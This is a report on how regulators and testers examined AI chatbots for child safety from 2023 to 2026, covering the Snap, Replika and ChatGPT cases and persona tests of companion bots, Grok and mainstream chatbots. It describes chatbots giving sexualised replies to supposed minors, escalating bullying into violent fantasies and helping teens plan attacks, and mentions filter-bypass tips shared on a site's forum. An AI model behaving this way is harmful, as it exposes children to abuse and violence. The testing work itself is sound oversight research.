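The code has inspired laws and guidance elsewhere, including in Ireland and Australia. California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a company would have had to assess, among other things, whether the service's design could expose them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce that risk. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued the state in December 2022.

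NetChoice's case is a serious challenge to design duties in general, because these duties can pressure publishers to withdraw lawful speech that the law never mentions. For example, a news site with teenage readers that publishes war photographs would have to tell the government in writing whether the pictures might harm those readers, and then address that risk. The easiest solution would be to remove the photographs. If the site could not tell who was under 18, adults would lose them too.

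In September 2023 a federal district court blocked the whole act while the case continued. In August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the assessment duty, finding that the duty probably violated the First Amendment by making companies act as censors for the state. It sent most of the rest back for closer examination. The district court blocked the whole act again in March 2025, partly because a service's content helped determine whether the act covered it. California appealed. All three rulings were preliminary and concerned which side was likely to win.

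Defenders of design duties can reply that most of these duties do not concern what anyone says. Switching off location sharing protects a child in the same way whether the app shows cartoons or war photographs. The Ninth Circuit left room for a duty to measure and disclose certain risks of a product, but it objected that California had asked about the risk of children seeing speech that the state disliked. An assessment of the risks from contact with strangers, spending or data collection would be much easier to defend. Feeds are harder, because whether a recommendation harms a child often depends on what is in the video.

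Britain also protects freedom of expression, but its courts weigh it against other rights more readily than American courts do. TikTok relied on freedom of expression in the appeal over its fine and lost. The American cases still matter for AI oversight because many leading developers are American companies. A duty to measure whether a model can break into a computer system looks like a product test, but a duty to judge whether a chatbot's opinions are bad for teenagers is closer to what the Ninth Circuit rejected.

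### What a written risk assessment proves

The law firm Wiggin's *The Children's Code in practice* calls the impact assessment the main way for a business to show it has considered the risks to children. Lawyers at Chambers argue that Reddit and MediaLab could have substantially reduced their fines by writing one. Neither company had a proper assessment for the period in question, so the ICO did not have to decide whether a poor one would have been enough.

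An assessment proves that a company had considered particular risks by a given date. A product team that has to write down how strangers could contact a 13-year-old may notice a problem while it is still easy to fix, and the company cannot later claim that nobody had thought of the risk. Regulators can also use the document to decide where to look. But it cannot prove that the safeguards work, because it describes them as the company believes or hopes they are.

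ICO staff discovered the problem with Imgur by switching off its "mature content" setting and looking at what was still there. If MediaLab, Imgur's owner, had written an assessment that identified violent and sexual images as a risk and listed that setting as the safeguard, a regulator who only read the assessment might have been satisfied.

A regulator can check a sample of a company's claims instead of repeating all of its work. Suppose an assessment contains 100 claims that an outsider could check, such as "an account with a registered age of 13 cannot receive messages from adults", and five of them are false. An examiner who checks ten at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one false claim, and one who checks 30 has an 84% chance. If a false claim leads to a full investigation, even a modest number of checks gives the company a good reason to test its safeguards before describing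 them.

An examiner can test a developer's claims only if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. "We take children's safety seriously" is too vague to check. An examiner can check a developer's report that a chatbot refused sexual role play with minors in 99% of tests, if the report also describes the test in full, including who decided what counted as a refusal. The examiner can then run some of the same conversations and add others that the developer has not seen.

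## The first chatbot cases, 2023–2025

When Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched its AI chatbot, My AI, on 27 February 2023, it had a written risk assessment that was three days old. Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, took until May 2024 to decide whether Snap had assessed the risks properly, and British teenagers could use the chatbot throughout. Its Italian counterpart, the Garante, instead first ordered the makers of two other chatbots, Replika and ChatGPT, to stop serving Italian users and then investigated.

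### Five risk assessments for My AI

Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, runs on a model from OpenAI. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) explains that Snap sends each message to OpenAI with earlier messages, the user's rough location if they share it, a note of whether they are under 18, and instructions on how the chatbot should behave. Snap then checks the answer against a list of terms and shows an error message if it finds one.

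At first, only paying subscribers could use My AI. In those first weeks, about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. Snap opened it to everyone in the UK on 19 April 2023. Snapchat had around 21 million monthly users there that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

The ICO met Snap the next day and later asked to see the risk assessment. Snap declined because it was still updating the document, so the ICO formally demanded it on 19 May. By 5 June the ICO had four versions. In all four, Snap had rated the risk to 13- to 17-year-olds as high even after safeguards and marked that risk as "accepted". A company that finds a high remaining risk must consult the ICO before it starts using the data, and Snap had not done so.

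On 6 October the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, proposing to make Snap stop using British users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a new assessment complied with the law. The ICO objected that Snap had given one-word risk ratings without reasons and had not considered the risks of advertising to teenagers through the chatbot. The two versions of the assessment that Snap wrote before opening My AI to everyone also contained no extra safeguards for teenagers, although Snap had written that teenagers faced greater risks.

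Snap delivered a fifth version of its risk assessment on 22 November, less than seven weeks after the notice. It described seven risks, including that teenagers might rely on the chatbot for emotional support and become isolated, and addressed each of the 15 standards of the children's code. The ICO found this version adequate and closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an order or a fine.

Snap said the "high" ratings had been a mistake and that its staff had judged the remaining risk to be medium. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The ICO accepted the explanation, though it noted that Snap had repeated such an important error four times in a process it called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

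### What the ICO did not examine

The ICO examined whether Snap had described its use of personal data and assessed the risks in enough detail, but did not decide whether Snap's conclusions were right. Snap had concluded, for instance, that people would if anything be more cautious about what they told My AI than about what they typed into a traditional search service. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question but took no view on the answer. It also made no finding on whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data, or on whether Snap could lawfully keep most conversations until users deleted them or closed their accounts.

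The ICO also does not report any tests of the chatbot's answers by its own staff. It had Snap's daily log of problems with those answers from April to June 2023, but cited the log to show that My AI was handling data on matters such as ethnicity and sexual orientation. The decision covers Snap's assessment only as it stood on 22 November 2023, so it does not decide whether Snap broke the law by launching My AI with a poor assessment.

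Snap made a few changes to My AI. It had removed a warning against sharing sensitive information from the notice shown to first-time users, and in December 2023 it introduced a revised notice that the ICO accepted as a safeguard against oversharing. By February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. But some of the safeguards in the fifth assessment were older. Snap had told the ICO in July 2023 that it was already informing OpenAI when a user was a minor. Snap also added voice messages to My AI during the investigation.

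### Replika and the missing age check

Replika, made by the American company Luka, is a companion chatbot that users can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. In early 2023 journalists tested it and reported that it had no filter for children and gave them wholly unsuitable answers. The Garante then did its own check and reported in its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) that Replika asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not block users who said they were underage.

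The Garante's president used an emergency power to act before its board could meet, and ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. Luka had 20 days to respond, and it blocked access from Italy.

The missing age check was one of the main grounds for the order. Children cannot enter into this kind of contract under Italian law, so Luka could not use a contract to justify processing their data. Because Luka could not tell children from adults, the Garante applied the order to all users.

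Luka asked the Garante to lift the order in March and again in April. On 22 June the Garante suspended it on six conditions, which it lists in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025):

- a new privacy policy that users see before they register
- an age gate on every registration page
- a waiting period, so that a child who fails the age gate cannot immediately enter another birth date
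- a simple way for users to exercise their data protection rights
- a plan for keeping under-18s out, possibly by analysing their language
- a plan for letting users report inappropriate answers

On 14 July Luka said it had met all six. The Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024, received no reply, and in April 2025 found that Luka had broken data protection law as of 2 February 2023. It fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release *AI*, which also announced a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model. The Garante marks the decision as under appeal.

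By then its staff had also tested the new age check and found it easy to get around. A child who had lied about their age could later enter their real birth date in their profile and keep chatting. A child could also avoid the 24-hour waiting period by opening a private browser window and giving a different email address, even an invented one. The chatbot asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unmistakably that they were under 18.

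### ChatGPT and the fine that a court annulled

The ChatGPT case began with a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, according to a later court judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI met the regulator on 5 April and offered to cooperate (Garante, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and set conditions for the service, including a public information campaign.

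Within weeks, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way for users to keep their data out of training, and an age verification system, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Besides missing age checks, the charges concerned the unreported data breach, the legal basis for training the model, the information given to users, and the earlier campaign, which the Garante said OpenAI had not carried out as ordered. AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate". The Cross-Border Data Forum article also questions the size of the fine, but considers the violations hard to dispute.

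The Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. EU data protection law has its own version of the country-of-origin principle, under which the regulator in the country where a company is established takes charge. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante notified OpenAI that proceedings had begun. The court held that the Garante had started the case lawfully but should then have handed it to the Irish regulator.

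The Garante had sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. The court rejected this division. In its view, a regulator's authority should not depend on a disputed judgement about when a violation ended, and splitting a case risks leaving two regulators in charge of it. Other national authorities had handed over their files on OpenAI.

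*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) argues that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch, since the Irish regulator may have no authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI came to Ireland. A company under investigation in a dozen countries could then escape all the pending fines by opening an office in one of those countries. The court's rule is simpler to apply, but it has a serious flaw if Ireland cannot take over. Luka had also tried to move its case by claiming to have an establishment in the Netherlands, but the Garante rejected the claim because Luka had not named the Dutch company.

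### Speed, evidence and effects

| | My AI | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal action to stop the service | Preliminary notice, seven months after launch | Immediate order after press tests | Order ten days after a data breach |
| Main evidence at that point | Snap's documents and answers | Press tests, user reviews and the Garante's own checks | Press reports of the breach |
| Access for local users | Never interrupted | Order in force for 140 days | Ban in force for 12 days |
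| Outcome | Closed without a fine | €5 million fine, under appeal | €15 million fine, annulled |

The Garante was much faster because it needed only enough evidence for a temporary measure. In Replika's case, that evidence also suited the question better. Luka later told the Garante that its mobile app had kept out under-18s even before the order, but the Garante found no age check at registration. The ICO's documents were better for finding out what Snap shared with OpenAI and with Microsoft, which supplied advertisements for My AI's answers, because users cannot see this sharing on screen.

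All three companies acted when they risked losing access to a market. Snap produced four weak assessments before the preliminary notice and a detailed one soon after it. OpenAI was offering to cooperate about a week after the ban. The Italian fines came much later, and neither has had a comparable effect. A court annulled one, and the other is still in dispute.

Italian adults lost access to Replika for months because Luka had not checked users' ages. This may have been more than an inconvenience for those who relied on it as a friend or partner. British teenagers, by contrast, kept access to My AI and remained exposed to any risks it posed.

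### Overreach and paperwork

One could reasonably object that the Garante punished adults for a failure to protect children. It could have given Luka two weeks to add an age gate, or blocked only new users. It also took more than four months to set conditions for Replika's return, compared with 12 days for OpenAI. The consultant Robert Grosvenor pointed out in Inquirer's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* that an age check also does nothing about other harms from AI, such as bias and discrimination.

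The Garante was right to act at once. Existing users could be children too, and the chatbot kept talking to people who said they were underage, so waiting two more weeks would have let those conversations continue. But the Garante should have told Luka in the same order what to fix, because delaying the conditions did not improve the evidence.

The ICO faces the opposite criticism, that it spent a year improving a document. Snap launched with an assessment that the ICO later described as "cursory", and replacing it was enough to close the case. Other companies could conclude that they can launch first and do the careful analysis if a regulator asks. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) tells the industry to address these risks before bringing products to market, but the Snap outcome gave companies little reason to fear ignoring that advice.

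Lawyers who read the decision were more positive. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on genAI enforcement* describes a regulator that worked with the company to reduce risks and kept its promise to support innovation. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons warned against dismissing the case as "nothing to see here". The review led to a revised warning and a detailed analysis of the risks to teenagers, without taking the service away from anyone. But the ICO could also have had some evidence about the safeguards if its staff had spent a few days chatting with My AI from teenage accounts.

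### Interim orders when one model serves many products

An interim stop order is harder to target at general-purpose AI than at Replika. If My AI gives a dangerous answer because of Snap's instructions, a regulator can stop My AI without affecting OpenAI's other customers. But if the fault is in OpenAI's model, stopping My AI leaves the danger in every other product that uses the model.

Suppose 500 products run on one model and a flaw affects a single companion app. An order against the model would also stop the 499 products without the flaw. If the flaw affects 400 products, the same order is just as disruptive but prevents far more harm. The regulator therefore needs to find out quickly whether the flaw comes from the model or from individual products, for example by putting the same questions to several products and to the model without the products' added instructions.

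It can also issue a narrower order, requiring the developer to exclude minors, switch off one function or go back to the previous version of the model, if that version is still ready to run. Or it can order the developer to stop training while existing products stay online. In August 2024 the Irish data protection regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed the following month to give up the practice permanently, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article. Stopping training is a good way to prevent harm from a future model, but it doesn't prevent harm from a model already in use.

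Fast orders also need limits, because a regulator acting on early evidence will sometimes be wrong. An order against a widely used model should expire after a few weeks unless a court or an independent panel extends it. EU data protection law already sets a similar limit. A national authority can take urgent provisional measures for up to three months, even where another country's regulator is in charge. The Tribunale di Roma listed this power among the exceptions to the rule it used to overturn the Garante's fine.

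A duty to redo a deficient risk assessment would suit general-purpose AI if it applied to both the developer and its customers. The ICO held Snap responsible for assessing My AI and treated OpenAI as a supplier that handled data on Snap's behalf. But OpenAI could study the model more closely than Snap could, though it could not know every way its customers would use it. The developer should therefore assess the model's abilities and failures, and each customer should assess its own users and safeguards. A developer that corrects its assessment should have to tell all its customers, because hundreds of their assessments may rely on the same mistake.

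The ICO's proposed order against Snap is a useful model for enforcing this duty, since it would have stopped My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment. For general-purpose AI, the regulator could first set a deadline and stop the riskiest use if the developer missed it. The regulator should test some of the safeguards before accepting the new assessment. Luka said in July 2023 that Replika's age check was ready, but the Garante did not publish its findings that the check could be bypassed until 21 months later.

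## How youth protection bodies tested chatbots in 2025 and 2026

The ICO closed its case on Snap's My AI without reporting any conversations between its own staff and the chatbot. German youth protection examiners have since tested chatbots directly. In September 2025, staff of jugendschutz.net talked to three companion chatbots, and in early 2026 they tested Grok. Between those two tests, the BzKJ ruled on a website that combined an image generator with a chatbot. Over the same winter, university researchers and a campaign group ran larger tests of the best-known chatbots.

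Most of these were persona tests, which need no permission from the company but are easy to do badly.

### Sixty character bots, approached from both sides

jugendschutz.net chose Character.AI, Talkie and FlowGPT, where people chat with characters that other users have made and can make their own. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, and Talkie's Android app has had more than 50 million downloads. The centre published its findings as *Charakter-Bots* (2026), with a focus on sexualised violence against minors.

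None of the three services checked users' ages, although their terms set a minimum age of 16 for Character.AI in the EU, 16 for Talkie in Germany and 13 for FlowGPT. Google's app store rated Character.AI as suitable from age 12, while Apple's rated it as suitable from age 18.

The testers exchanged text messages in German and English with about 60 public bots. They reused the same phrasings where they could, to limit their own influence on the replies. They kept explicit wording to a minimum because nobody outside the companies knows what happens to the messages. They also took care not to generate text that would be a crime.

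In some conversations the testers posed as adults and made sexual approaches to bots that played minors. Some bots refused or called the approach inappropriate, and Character.AI sometimes declined to send the message or referred the tester to a counselling service. But when the testers spent more time, they got sexualised dialogue from bots playing minors on all three services. FlowGPT's bots went furthest and fastest, and some produced such dialogue unprompted.

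In other conversations, the testers posed as minors and talked to bots that played adults. As long as they gave no age, they could mostly discuss sexual topics on all three services. Once they said they were children, some bots stopped or warned against what the bots themselves had just suggested. Others continued even after the tester repeated the age several times. On Talkie, one bot proposed a romantic relationship to a tester posing as an 11-year-old.

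jugendschutz.net takes the refusals as a sign that the services recognise sexual content involving minors and do not want it. So the companies had a rule, but the bots followed it only in some conversations. An examiner who had tested only one or two bots could have reported in good faith either that the rule worked or that it failed.

The centre also created private bots of its own to see what the services would let through. Filters caught some words in a character's name but hardly any in its description. The finished bots again varied. Some refused sexual topics even though their descriptions invited them, while one on Character.AI asked a supposed child for a photo and a phone number and suggested moving to a messaging app. Although a fictional character can't move to another app, a child who comes to see such requests as normal is easier for an adult to approach in the same way.

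Finally, the examiners compared how users could complain. Character.AI let users report a single message and Talkie only a whole chat, while FlowGPT offered a general email address and a link to a Discord server. Having a complaint form does not mean that anyone answers it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

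### What Grok refused in 2025 and produced in 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on X and on its own website. jugendschutz.net tested it in the summer of 2025 and repeated some of the requests early in 2026. A request for a picture of a man in Nazi uniform produced an image without banned symbols in June 2025, but the same wording produced one with a swastika in January 2026. In August 2025 Grok declined to compile social media posts that cast doubt on the Holocaust, on the grounds that this could spread misinformation. A few months later the same request produced a list of 20 such posts with account names and links, but no historical context. *Grok* (2026) concludes that xAI had apparently relaxed its rules within about six months.

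The centre also invented a scenario in which schoolboys want help bullying classmates in a group chat. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refused. Grok complied and then offered to make the messages nastier. The testers mostly just accepted its suggestions, and within a few steps Grok was writing detailed fantasies of torture, rape and murder. They reproduced this in three test runs, using Grok both in X and on its separate website.

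The worst material came from a design feature, the chatbot's offer to continue, which makes this a usage risk as much as a content harm. A test of single questions and answers would have missed it and recorded only some cruel messages. Kaun (2026), in slides for CCDH, reports that follow-up prompts appeared in 9% of answers from an older ChatGPT model and in 99% from its successor, GPT-5. Such offers are harmless when a pupil is practising fractions but dangerous when they keep making a bad conversation worse, so examiners have to accept them and see where they lead.

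German law gave the centre weaker grounds for action than these findings suggest. Creating a banned symbol in a private chat is not necessarily illegal, because the offence is often distributing it. Grok shows most of its answers only to the user, who decides what to do with them. The centre worries that teenagers will pass on such pictures without knowing that they may be committing a crime.

### How the BzKJ weighed a website's safeguards

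The website that the BzKJ's review board considered in December 2025 distributed what its users made. According to BzKJ (2026), visitors could generate unlimited images in more than 70 styles for free, without registering, and then turn a picture into a chatbot with an adjustable character. Much of what the site could produce was innocent, such as a creature that was part hamster and part loaf of bread. But its galleries also contained sexual abuse images of minors, and users could generate more of them and have the chatbots write matching text.

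The operator could point to two safeguards. The site refused certain prompts, and a second filter was supposed to block harmful pictures before they appeared. The board gave both little weight because advice on bypassing them was easy to find on the site's own forum. It also thought minors might see the filters as a challenge and find it rewarding to get past them.

The board also considered that some users had posted protests against the abuse images in the same galleries and forums, but it did not think these created enough distance from the material. It acknowledged the many harmless pictures but decided that the protection of minors outweighed the operator's freedom of expression and artistic freedom. The agency put the relevant page of the site on the non-public part of its list, which avoids advertising the address.

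A board that rates a film judges what is in the film, but here the board also considered the site's potential to produce new abuse images. It called that potential impossible to estimate and treated the tricks in the forum as a fraction of those that would work. Potential alone would be too broad a reason to list a site, because a determined expert can probably make most image generators produce something illegal, and a regulator could then list nearly all of them. The board also based its decision on the illegal pictures the site stored and the instructions it hosted for making others.

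The board's treatment of the safeguards is the useful part for general-purpose AI. The board considered whether filters existed and how well they worked on a cooperative user, but it also looked at what an ordinary visitor could easily reach, including material outside the filter's code. An examiner could apply the same standard to a chatbot by spending an hour in the forums where its users exchange tips before deciding how much to rely on its filters.

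### Five chatbots that could work out a child's age

The character bots sometimes changed their responses when a tester mentioned an age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, an audit by Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), examines whether mainstream chatbots act on this information. The audit covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. The privacy policies of all five exclude children under 13, although Google makes an exception for accounts that a parent supervises.

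The researchers wrote messages for invented users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match. Some messages revealed the age directly, through a birthday or school year, while others hinted at it through a sum from second-grade maths or a question about a cartoon. Two comparison groups, of teenagers and adults, asked about topics such as college courses and salaries. After each message, the researchers used a script to prompt the chatbot to estimate the user's age. The script ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot would still answer.

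Every experiment ran three times in a fresh private browser window, for a total of 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges. When a user posing as a child had stated an age, the chatbots classified the user as under 13 in 93% of the short conversations and 99% of the long ones. The rate was 19% after a single hint and 42% after six hints in one conversation.

In 720 experiments with child personas, none of the chatbots blocked the child, and they wrote the requested poem about dogs every time. Two answers suggested having a trusted adult around, but neither mentioned parental consent.

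As a positive control, the researchers built their own chatbot on Google's Gemini 3 and instructed it to end conversations with under-13s. In the short conversations, it stopped 59 of 60 children who stated their age and 6 of 72 who only gave a hint. In the long conversations, it stopped every child before the fourth age question. This shows that the test could detect blocks, which makes the finding of zero blocks much more convincing. It also suggests that such a block is not hard to build.

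Figueira and colleagues go further and suspect "willful ignorance". The chatbots were less likely to guess an age when the hints pointed to a child, and Meta AI answered in childish language long before it would guess that the user was a child. This is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. Parents also ask about cartoons, so a question about them is weaker evidence of age than one about negotiating a salary. A company may also have told its chatbot to be careful about guessing ages for privacy reasons. The finding that no child was turned away holds regardless of motive.

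The audit's results depend on how the researchers accessed the chatbots. They used all five without an account because they needed a clean start for each experiment. OpenAI has announced that it estimates users' ages internally to keep under-18s away from unsuitable content. If that system relies on an account's history, the audit could not have triggered it.

### Ten chatbots and a boy with violent plans

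CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested what chatbots tell a teenager who seems to be planning an attack. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots tested as the five from the audit plus Claude, DeepSeek, My AI, Character.AI and Replika. CCDH published the results as *Killer Apps* in March 2026.

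In each conversation, two messages established that the boy might be considering violence, and two more asked for practical help. With two requests for help in each of 18 scenarios and two attempts at each scenario, there were 72 answers per chatbot and 720 in all, the total given in Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

On average, the chatbots helped users plan violent attacks about three-quarters of the time and discouraged them in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The title quotes DeepSeek's farewell to a user who had asked about rifles. *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Perplexity helped in every case and Meta AI in 97%. Claude refused 68% of requests and My AI refused 54%. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven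 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

CCDH campaigns for stricter rules and has an interest in alarming results, so the test's design should be examined closely but not dismissed. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading". One difficulty is that much of what the boys asked for, such as the location of a shop or a map of a building, is public and harmless in most conversations. Only the earlier messages made the requests sinister. The test therefore measured whether a chatbot takes earlier messages into account when it answers later ones, and Claude's refusals show that this is possible. It did not measure how much the answers would have helped an attacker, which would require knowing what the same boy could find with a search engine.

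### What sixty conversations can and cannot prove

jugendschutz.net tested 60 bots across three services and used suspicious search terms to find some of them. This is a tiny sample, since Character.AI has some 18 million characters by one published count. The results still show that bots on all three services engaged in sexualised conversations with supposed minors, but they cannot be used to estimate how often real children have such conversations.

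Repeating a test helps to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, and the number of runs needed depends on the result. Three runs are enough to show that a failure is common if it appears in all three, as the escalation in Grok did. If the runs were independent, meaning that an outcome in one did not make the same outcome more likely in another, a behaviour that occurs less than 37% of the time would appear in all three runs in fewer than 5% of such tests.

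A clean result needs far more. Suppose a tester holds 60 independent conversations with a chatbot and finds nothing wrong. The highest failure rate *p* still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the one at which 60 clean results in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The chatbot could fail in nearly 5% of conversations and still have passed the test. If the 60 conversations were split evenly among three services, each service would have had only 20, and could fail in up to about 14% of conversations and still have passed.

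Companion chatbots add a complication that a film examiner never had to deal with. All three services in the German study let users ask for alternative replies, and Character.AI offers up to 30. jugendschutz.net found that the services often filtered the first reply, while unsuitable ones repeatedly turned up among the alternatives. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being unsuitable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 30 is unsuitable is then

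1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

If a tester reads only first replies and finds no unsuitable ones among 60, the failure rate could still be 4.9%. At that rate, a teenager who looks through all 30 alternatives in one sitting has about a 78% chance of finding at least one unsuitable reply.

The alternatives are certainly not fully independent, because they all answer the same message from the same character. In the extreme case, 5% of conversations would produce only unsuitable replies and the other 95% none, so a user who looked at all 30 alternatives would be no more likely to see one than a user who read only the first. If a real service has an average failure rate of 5%, the chance of seeing at least one unsuitable reply among the 30 lies between 5% and 79%. An examiner can find out whether failures cluster by recording every alternative instead of only the first bad one, though this takes longer.

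The same caution applies to the 720 answers that CCDH collected. If all 72 answers from each chatbot were independent, Claude's 68% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a difference as large as the one between Claude and My AI would arise by chance nearly one time in ten if both were equally strict. But each conversation contributed two answers, and a chatbot that has refused one request will probably refuse the next. If the two answers always matched, the test would contain only 36 independent results per chatbot, and Claude's margin would grow to 15 points. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is too large to attribute to chance even then, but the ranking of the chatbots in the middle might not be reliable.

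CCDH's headline figure of eight in ten chatbots is also a little fragile. It counts those that helped in more than half of the tests, and ChatGPT, at 61%, was close enough that it could have scored half or below in another round.

The age audit had the opposite problem, with many conversations but only five chatbots. By the end of about 400 conversations, the chatbots had correctly identified a child, and they never blocked the child. This is overwhelming evidence about these five products, but a product either has an age gate or lacks one, so the 400th conversation added very little to the 40th. To learn how common such gates are, the researchers would have needed more chatbots but could have run fewer conversations.

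### Comparison groups

*Killer Apps* reports what chatbots told 13-year-old boys, but the published figures don't include adults who asked the same questions, so they don't show whether the boys' age affected the answers. If adults also got help in 75% of cases, the chatbots were ignoring age. If adults got help in 95% of cases, the chatbots were protecting children to some extent, though badly. These two results would call for different remedies.

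The CCDH test also lacks a comparison in which the final requests are sent without the violent messages before them. A chatbot that refuses to tell anyone where to buy a kitchen knife would do well in the test, even though it would be unhelpful to people who want one for cooking. Scoring refusals without measuring how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests rewards the product that refuses most, and a regulator that published such scores would push companies to make their chatbots refuse more.

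jugendschutz.net had the beginnings of a control in its character bot study. The same tester talked to the same bot before and after revealing an age, so the change in the bot's behaviour is reasonably good evidence that the age mattered. The comparison between adult and minor personas is weaker, because the supposed adults talked to different bots about different things. In the Grok test, ChatGPT and Gemini served as the comparison, and their refusals are the best answer to a company that calls a safeguard technically impossible.

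The academic audit had the most careful design of these tests. It included teenagers, adults and children of four ages, three repetitions, and two people who independently labelled a third of the data and agreed almost perfectly. An AI model then labelled the rest, and matched the human labels 94% of the time. That agreement is high enough to compare 19% with 42%, but too low to reliably count something that happens in 0.3% of cases, because the labelling errors could outnumber the events. Another weakness is that the labeller was Gemini, from the same family as one of the chatbots under test.

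Adults wrote all the messages in these persona tests, and even a perfect design can't remove that limit. The auditors based theirs on curricula and age ratings because no collection of real conversations between children and chatbots existed, and gathering one would have raised ethical problems. Real children change the subject, get bored, come back at midnight and tell a chatbot things that no examiner would think of. A test of 23 exchanges also can't reproduce a six-month friendship, which is where the media researcher Stephan Dreyer suspected the main danger of companion chatbots lay.

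### When the product changes under the test

Google responded to the CCDH test by saying that the tested model no longer powered Gemini. OpenAI also said it had updated its model since the test. Both answers may well have been correct, because at least three months passed between the tests and publication.

New versions are not reliably safer. Kaun describes an earlier CCDH test in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one depressed, one fixated on her weight and one keen to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 43% of their questions. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a new approach to safe answers, and when CCDH tested the same subjects again, the figure was 53%. A tester needs about 390 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer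 answers, the tester can often conclude only that the new version showed no sign of improvement.

Chance could also explain the differences found in the German comparison of Grok over time. If Grok's image generator had added a banned symbol half the time in both years, the probability of a clean picture in June followed by a swastika in January would be 25%. But Grok's response to the request about Holocaust posts changed in the same direction. If that response had also been equally likely to go either way each time, and independent of the first, the probability of both changes would be about 6%. A real change is therefore likely, and repeating each request a dozen times in each year would have made it nearly certain with little extra work.

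The comparison was possible because jugendschutz.net had kept the exact wording of its 2025 prompts. An examiner who saves the wording, the date, the language, the account settings and every reply can repeat a test in an afternoon when the company announces an update. Publishing the prompts is less wise, because the company could fix only the replies to those prompts, and some of the prompts would serve as instructions for misuse.

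### What remains invisible from outside

A chatbot's safeguards can be in several places at once. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) distinguishes the model itself, the minimal version that companies sell to other developers, and the consumer product with its extra filters and instructions. It tested four chatbots through both the developer version and the ordinary website, which allows at least a guess at where a safeguard is. The German examiners had access only to the consumer product, so they could see that Grok had changed but not whether xAI had retrained the model, rewritten its hidden instructions or switched off a filter.

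My AI refused more than half of the requests in the CCDH test, while ChatGPT helped with 61%, even though Gizmodo calls My AI just a wrapper around ChatGPT. Snap's own instructions and filters may explain the difference, or Snap may have been using another version of the model, but testers can't tell which by chatting with the product.

Transcripts can misrepresent what a bot wrote. Talkie lets users edit a bot's replies, and the edited text then looks like the bot's own. jugendschutz.net knows whether its own staff edited a reply, but a complaint from the public based on a screenshot is much harder to judge without the company's records.

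An outside tester also can't see what a company notices. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer while a separate system flags the conversation for staff. OpenAI had flagged and banned the account of the suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the attack, without alerting the police. A tester posing as a would-be attacker might have found their account banned, but would not have learned who had read the conversation or why no one called the police.

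Only the company's logs could show how many children a year receive romantic advances from its bots, and evaluators with inside access could check the count. Persona tests are still the right way to find out what to look for in the logs, because a company won't count a kind of failure it has never imagined.

### What the tests led to

The consequences were modest, and only some of them can be traced to the test that preceded them.

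| Test | What followed |
|---|---|
| Character bots, September 2025 | Deletion of one illegal profile picture; Character.AI later raised its minimum age for chats to 18, with no known link to the test |
| Grok, 2025 and early 2026 | Nothing traceable |
| Website with image generator and chatbot, December 2025 | Listing as harmful to minors |
| Age audit, winter 2025–26 | Nothing traceable |
| Violence test, winter 2025 | Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes; Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models |

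jugendschutz.net found an abuse image on a user's profile and reported it to the partner hotline in the United States, and the image was deleted. For a single illegal file, this old system works as well with a chatbot company as with any other host.

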